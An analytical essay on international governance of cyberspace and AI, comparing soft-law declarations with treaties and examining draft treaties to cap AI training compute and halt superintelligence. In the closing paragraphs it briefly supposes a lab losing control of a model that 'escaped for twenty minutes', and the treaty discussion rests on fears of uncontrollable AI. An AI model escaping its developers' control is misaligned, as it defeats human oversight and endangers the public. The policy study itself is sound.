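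UN reports do not name offenders, but the problem governments describe in them has grown worse. In 2015 the experts wrote that states were becoming more likely to use cyberattacks in future conflicts. In 2025 governments wrote that this had already happened in several regions, and that malicious activity by states and others was still increasing. In a statement to the same working group, the Arab Group said its members had seen direct violations of humanitarian law by digital means in the Middle East. Paul Meyer, an adviser to the peace foundation ICT4Peace, concludes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to write norms (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*).

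This is strong evidence that the norms do not reliably restrain states, but it can't prove that they have no effect. If a general decides against attacking a hospital network because of the norms, outsiders will probably never hear about it. The norms also gave the White House a standard that Iran's government had accepted at the UN, which made the accusation over Albania harder to dismiss as an American opinion.

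The clearest practical result is a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a serious cyber incident. The 2013 experts suggested exchanging such contacts, and the 2015 experts recommended a directory. Although the recommendation was fairly uncontroversial, the UN did not launch the directory until May 2024, nine years later. The UN sends the contacts a test message every six months. If a country's air traffic system fails and the network traffic involved seems to come from another country, its officials can now ask that country's government directly before deciding that it was an attack.

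### The cost of a settled text

Since 2013, governments have repeatedly agreed that they could develop more norms, but they have not agreed on any since 2015. They discussed several proposals before the 2025 report and left them all for the new forum. Their checklist of practical steps for carrying out the eleven existing norms is also unfinished.

The consensus rule explains much of this, because any government can block a new norm. Reopening the text also lets other governments demand changes in return, so the norms' supporters may prefer to defend the existing norms. Gafoor made a similar argument in July 2025. According to Digital Watch, he called his draft a "finely balanced package" and warned delegates that reopening it could upset the balance.

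Delegates had already cut a lot from the report to reach that balance. El Salvador complained that the final version no longer names the health, maritime, aviation, finance, energy and water sectors as critical infrastructure, although governments had agreed on that list in 2024. Governments reaffirmed the 2024 report as a whole, so diplomats can still use the list, but they now have to cite the older text and explain why the newer one leaves it out.

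El Salvador also regretted the loss of a sentence saying that a cyberattack could count as a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of an attack by traditional means. A proposed thematic group on international law was dropped too, even though El Salvador, Egypt, Brazil and the Arab Group all wanted one. The final report's section on international law mentions neither self-defence nor countermeasures, eight years after the United States tried to get them into a text.

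Observers outside government were pleased that the report passed but unhappy with its content. Jeffrey Bean of the Observer Research Foundation America found that delegates had weakened meaningful language on carrying out the norms (Bean, *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*). Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) questioned what had been given up to reach consensus. In April 2026 the same group warned that the new forum could become slower and less ambitious if governments treat consensus as requiring unanimity (Global Partners Digital, 2026).

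Russia, the United States and China have all accepted the current norms, which is the main reason the list is worth defending. A vote might produce stronger norms, but any of the three could then say that it had never accepted them. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what talks on military AI could learn from the list.

The Arab Group plans to raise the lack of a group on international law again at the forum's first review conference, which will probably be around 2030 because the forum works in five-year cycles. Any government will still be able to block a proposal to create the group.

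## What the cases share, where they differ, and what wider research finds

Four of the ten texts in this table had much of their content written into binding rules: the OECD's definition of an AI system, the Asilomar statement, the UN's 1963 declaration on outer space and the guidelines on nuclear accidents. The other six have led to less so far, such as an institution, a phrase, or a list that governments reaffirm but do not extend.

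| Earlier text | Who agreed, and by what rule | Later text | What it took over | What dropped out | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI system, November 2023 | OECD governments, by consensus | EU AI Act and Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | the definition, almost whole | nothing important | about six months |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, by endorsement | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | possibly one reworded sentence | the warning of catastrophic harm | 27 months |
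| Asilomar statement, February 1975 | invited scientists, by show of hands | US guidelines for laboratories, 1976 | precautions matched to the estimated risk | a section on compliance, which the organisers had already removed | about a year |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | individual scientists, by signature | Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | possibly one phrase | the red lines themselves | two months |
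| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members, without a vote | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | a scientific panel, a dialogue and some wording | nothing from the Compact, though drafters removed a planned declaration | 11 months |
| Draft on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | government experts, by provisional consensus | the experts' final report, September 2026 | a looser definition and the basic structure | ethics, the limits on making unlawful weapons, several safeguards | under nine months |
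| Declaration on outer space, December 1963 | UN members, without a vote | Outer Space Treaty, December 1966 | all nine principles | liability to countries outside the treaty | three years |
| Guidelines on nuclear accidents, 1984 and 1985 | government specialists; the IAEA then published the texts | two conventions, September 1986 | most of the technical clauses | joint emergency planning | 32 and 20 months |
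| NETmundial statement, April 2014 | everyone who came, by acclamation, with Russia objecting | UN review, December 2025 | little that anyone can trace | flexible roles for governments and others | over 11 years |
| Norms for cyberspace, 2015 | experts from 20 governments, by consensus | UN report, July 2025 | all eleven norms | nothing from the list | ten years |

The way a document was adopted explains little about whether binding rules followed. The General Assembly adopted the space declaration without a vote, and a treaty followed three years later. It backed the cyber norms in 2015, also without a vote, and there is still no treaty. The Asilomar scientists had no public authority and settled their differences by a show of hands, yet binding guidelines followed in about a year.

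A more important factor was whether someone with the power to make binding rules already wanted to make them. The NIH and the EU's lawmakers did, as did the superpowers before the Moon landings and governments after Chernobyl. In all four cases, the earlier text was also narrow and nearly ready to use, so officials could copy it without first working out what it meant.

The parts that dropped out were usually those that would have placed a burden on someone, such as liability to outsiders, joint evacuation plans or a duty to make weapons predictable. The eleven cyber norms remain intact, but no UN body checks whether states observe them, so keeping them places little burden on states.

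These ten cases probably make consensus documents look more influential than they are, because each has a later text to compare it with. Guidelines that everyone ignored have no such text, and most AI governance initiatives will never have one.

### Degrees of bindingness

Lawyers often sort international texts into hard law and soft law, a distinction that is partly one of degree. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise and legally binding, with a third party, such as a court, authorized to apply it. A text becomes softer as it loses any of these features. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) notes that scholars do not fully agree about the concept of soft law.

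The three properties can vary separately. The Asilomar statement was precise enough to specify which gloves researchers should wear, but it was not binding. The Council of Europe's AI treaty will be binding once it takes effect, but it leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they deal with private companies. The conventions on nuclear accidents are binding and fairly precise, yet a state can opt out of compulsory arbitration. So a government that moves from a declaration to a treaty may gain less than the change of name suggests.

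### What a non-binding text can offer

The simplest argument for soft law comes from game theory. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way to arrange it beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice was better than the alternatives, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

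A written text can create a focal point where none exists. The OECD's definition of an AI system worked roughly like this, because most governments cared less about the exact wording than about using the same wording as their trading partners. The argument is much weaker when a state gains by departing from the text. A state that wants to hack a rival's power grid already knows the norm against it, so putting that norm in writing is unlikely to change what it does.

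Soft texts are also easier to agree on. Abbott and Snidal count this among the main advantages of such texts, along with a smaller loss of sovereignty and more room for compromise between unequal parties. A minister can usually endorse a declaration without asking parliament. If a treaty follows, its drafters may be able to use the earlier work, as they did for the Outer Space Treaty.

Governments can also try out a rule before they commit to it and correct it if it works badly, as the OECD did with its definition. But a trial is useful only if somebody records the results. States have had more than ten years to test the cyber norms, and the UN still has no agreed account of who broke them.

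The last argument is that a non-binding promise creates expectations that are damaging to defy. The White House relied on such expectations when it accused Iran over the cyberattack on Albania. Abbott and Snidal mostly explain international law by the interests of those who make it, but they also give weight to shared norms and to companies and campaigners, who can quote a government's promise back to it.

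Treaties depend on reputation too. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty in which the NATO countries and China limit the computing power that developers may use for training. Assuming that no signatory can switch off another's chips, he argues that a great power would comply mainly because breaking the treaty would damage its reputation, which is also the main reason to keep a non-binding promise. A treaty may deter cheating more than such a promise does, but probably not by as much as its legal status implies.

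### One draft on the table

Negotiators can save a lot of time by working from a single draft. If thirty delegations each bring their own, they have to argue about whose to use before they can discuss the subject, and every change looks like a defeat for somebody. With a single negotiating text, a chair or mediator writes one draft and asks the parties what is wrong with it, without yet asking them to accept it. The drafter keeps revising it and asking again until further changes would lose as much support as they gained.

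The third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which lasted from 1973 to 1982, is the best-known example. Its subjects included fishing, shipping lanes and mining on the deep seabed. By early 1975 delegates had many rival proposals but no common draft, so the chairs of the three main committees wrote an "informal single negotiating text". It served only as a basis for negotiation and had no other standing. The chairs revised it in 1976, and the conference combined its parts into one text in 1977. Later changes had to come out of the negotiations and have wide support in the full conference.

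A combined draft let countries trade concessions across subjects. A coastal state could accept free passage for foreign ships through its straits because the same document gave it rights over fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore. In separate talks on straits, it would have had little reason to agree.

The method did not win every country's support for the result. The United States objected to the rules on seabed mining and asked for a vote in April 1982. The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. It took effect only in November 1994, after 60 countries had ratified it. Governments rewrote the mining rules that year to bring in the industrial countries, but the United States still has not joined.

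A single text also gives a lot of power to whoever drafts it, which is partly why the chair's draft was so disputed at the plastics talks. It does not protect a deal from late demands for cuts, as the talks on autonomous weapons showed. The technique works best when the parties want a deal but have trouble finding one.

### Does soft law get in the way?

Some scholars think non-binding texts can do harm. The French lawyer Prosper Weil warned in 1983 that if lawyers treat obligation as a matter of degree, people will find it harder to tell a duty from a wish, and real duties will lose authority. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, who studied the transatlantic dispute over genetically modified food, argued in 2010 that non-binding texts are not always a step towards binding ones. When powerful states disagree about who should gain, they may use a non-binding text to weaken a binding one, or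 the reverse.

The cyber norms are the most plausible example here of a soft text delaying a binding one, although Western governments might well have refused a treaty anyway. Nobody has produced the evidence needed to show that soft law caused the delay, which is that a government was ready to negotiate and changed its mind because of the norms.

Critics also say that soft law favours powerful states, which can ignore a declaration with few consequences, while weaker states have no court to turn to when that happens. Drafting can also be unequal, because the OECD's members are mostly rich and other countries now face its definition of AI in laws they had no part in writing.

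Treaties have the same problem, though. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan would have been extremely hard law, and according to one of these works, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, after each superpower had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Critics accuse that treaty of dividing the world into nuclear haves and have-nots.

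The complaint about vague wording is harder to answer, as the long argument over "enhanced cooperation" on internet policy shows. Vague wording may be worth accepting if it keeps people talking until they can agree on something better, but it does damage when ministers think they have settled a question and stop working on it.

One way around the problem is for a smaller group to make joint pledges alongside the main statement. The United States introduced such pledges for the Nuclear Security Summits and called them gift baskets. At the 2012 summit in Seoul, more than 30 countries took part in fourteen of them. The AI summits have worked in a similar way without using the name, since their most specific results came from side papers.

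### Comparing many agreements

Individual cases can support almost any of these arguments, so studies of many cases are useful. In 1998 David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff published fourteen case studies on how countries carried out environmental agreements, covering eight subjects from whaling to air pollution. They found that non-binding commitments sometimes changed behaviour more than binding ones did. Governments that were unsure whether they could meet a target tended to weaken it in a treaty, but were willing to set an ambitious one in a declaration.

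The wider research includes a case on North Sea pollution. In 1987, ministers promised to cut the nutrients and certain toxic substances reaching the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. Their pledge was much more specific than the binding conventions of the time, and a stronger convention followed in 1992. Several countries met the target for phosphorus, but most missed the one for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms.

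Making a text binding does not guarantee results either. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled 224 studies of treaties' effects and concluded that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce the intended results. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help.

Neither study is close to an experiment, because governments choose the form of an agreement. They may choose a declaration for problems they already mean to solve, or a treaty for those where they expect cheating. The results do suggest that an ambitious declaration can be worth more than a weak treaty, at least when the countries involved trust one another as much as those around the North Sea did in 1987, which the United States and China do not.

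### Shared words and shared commitments

Research on AI guidelines has mostly counted what they contain. The best-known count, by Anna Jobin and colleagues in 2019, covered 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. As Natorski points out, the same study found substantial differences in the documents' interpretations of these principles and their guidance on applying them. A 2023 review of 200 guidelines by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues largely confirmed the list and added reliability and safety. Most of the guidelines it reviewed came from companies and governments, with fewer from international organisations.

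Golpayegani and colleagues looked only at texts from international bodies. They used software to find recurring topics in 13 documents published between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher also coded six of them by hand, producing 157 concepts that the team sorted into ten themes. Eight of the 13 documents came from EU bodies, so the apparent international agreement may partly reflect repetition across EU documents. The team concluded that governments need to move beyond high-level principles.

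Counting words can hide large differences in what guidelines ask for. One guideline might use "transparency" to mean that a chatbot should tell users it is a machine, while another might mean that a developer should open its training records to a regulator. Both count the same, even though a company could meet the first demand within hours but might go to court over the second.

Even a shared legal definition commits governments to very little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 study, looked for rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It notes that the Council of Europe's treaty shares the OECD's definition but deals with AI in general, not with what these models can do. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the treaty, but doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

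Governments can also make the same commitment in different words. After the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026, each side announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and the sentences match almost exactly, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". This difference is not evidence of a dispute, just as shared use of the word "transparency" is not evidence of agreement.

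### Two draft treaties on advanced AI

Some researchers have drafted treaties without first producing a consensus document. An early example, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Two drafts from 2025 rest on quite different assumptions about what governments would first have to agree on.

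*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would allow AI development to continue under supervision. The treaty would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and of its developer's security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

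Governments could join this treaty without believing that AI might wipe out humanity, but they would have to agree on what counts as evidence of danger, which is also difficult. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to design tests that are valid, reliable and complete, and that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Each institute might also be able to fully examine only the models built in its own country. American officials would then have to accept a Chinese verdict on a Chinese model, and vice versa. Governments that disagreed about a test result would still disagree about the danger, and one of them would want a rival's project stopped.

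Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the research institute MIRI and want to halt progress towards AI that is far better than people at every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement. It has fifteen articles, and its main restrictions are these:

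- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 calculations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring.
- Owners of more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in monitored facilities.
- States ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty impossible to verify.
- As a last resort, a state may sabotage or bomb a project that is trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that has not joined.

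The reason for the ban on research is that a limit on computation alone would quickly become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 calculations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without being monitored.

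The text borrows heavily from older treaties. Its withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, comes almost word for word from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Reusing agreed language saves drafting time, but states would still have to reach new agreement on the thresholds and on the right to bomb a data centre.

### What governments would have to believe

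Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop developing AI. Their treaty assumes that both governments will come to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves, no matter who builds it. Most of its provisions depend on that belief. A country that did not share it would have no reason to admit inspectors and would regard an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

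They also argue that a government could support a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment or military instability. That may be enough to get signatures, but Finke points out that it causes trouble later, when the parties have to decide whether to relax the limits. Suppose one government signed because it feared losing control of AI and another because it feared mass unemployment. If researchers show convincingly ten years later that they can control very capable systems, the first government will want to lift the limit, but the second will see no reason to, since a well-controlled system can take just as many jobs.

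Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest several conditions, including many years of success in solving AI control problems.

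The two proposals also differ on how a state can leave. Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because a country outside the treaty might build a competitive data centre in about that time. Under the MIRI draft, a state must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its AI chips before it leaves, and others may still use force against it afterwards. The stricter rule protects the treaty better if everyone has joined, but it probably also makes governments more reluctant to join.

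### From a joint declaration to binding limits

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch how the United States and China might get from the present situation to their treaty. They call it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It begins with a consensus document:

1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking AI chips and studying ways to verify limits.
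2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most important systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Other countries begin to make voluntary disclosures.
3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test methods of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work on controlling superintelligence and on its social effects.
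6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages resemble things that governments have done before. The promise on cyberattacks would repeat part of the UN norm on critical infrastructure in stronger terms, and that norm's record is a reason for caution. The third stage is a much bigger step because it requires both countries to stop what they are doing, while the earlier stages only require each to tell the other about it. Nothing in the first two stages would make them want to stop. Better information might, if it showed each side that the other's systems were dangerous, but it might also show one side that it was ahead.

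People who share MIRI's fears disagree about whether to go step by step. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against taking smaller steps first, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. The nuclear history that Hatz reviews gives this some support. Between 1944 and 1951, officials seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive, and then the opportunity passed. But all of those proposals failed, so an opening for radical ideas is not enough. Several of the cases in the table suggest that preparation helps when a shock comes, and the early stages would at least provide people who know each other and tested methods.

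The two governments have so far announced the incident channel, which belongs to the second stage, without the joint declaration that comes first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the next AI talks would take place in November.

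Those talks had still not happened on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Specialists had to settle the same kind of question when they wrote the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents. An American official whose laboratory has lost control of a model would need to know whom to call in Beijing, and whether to report a model that escaped for twenty minutes and did no damage.
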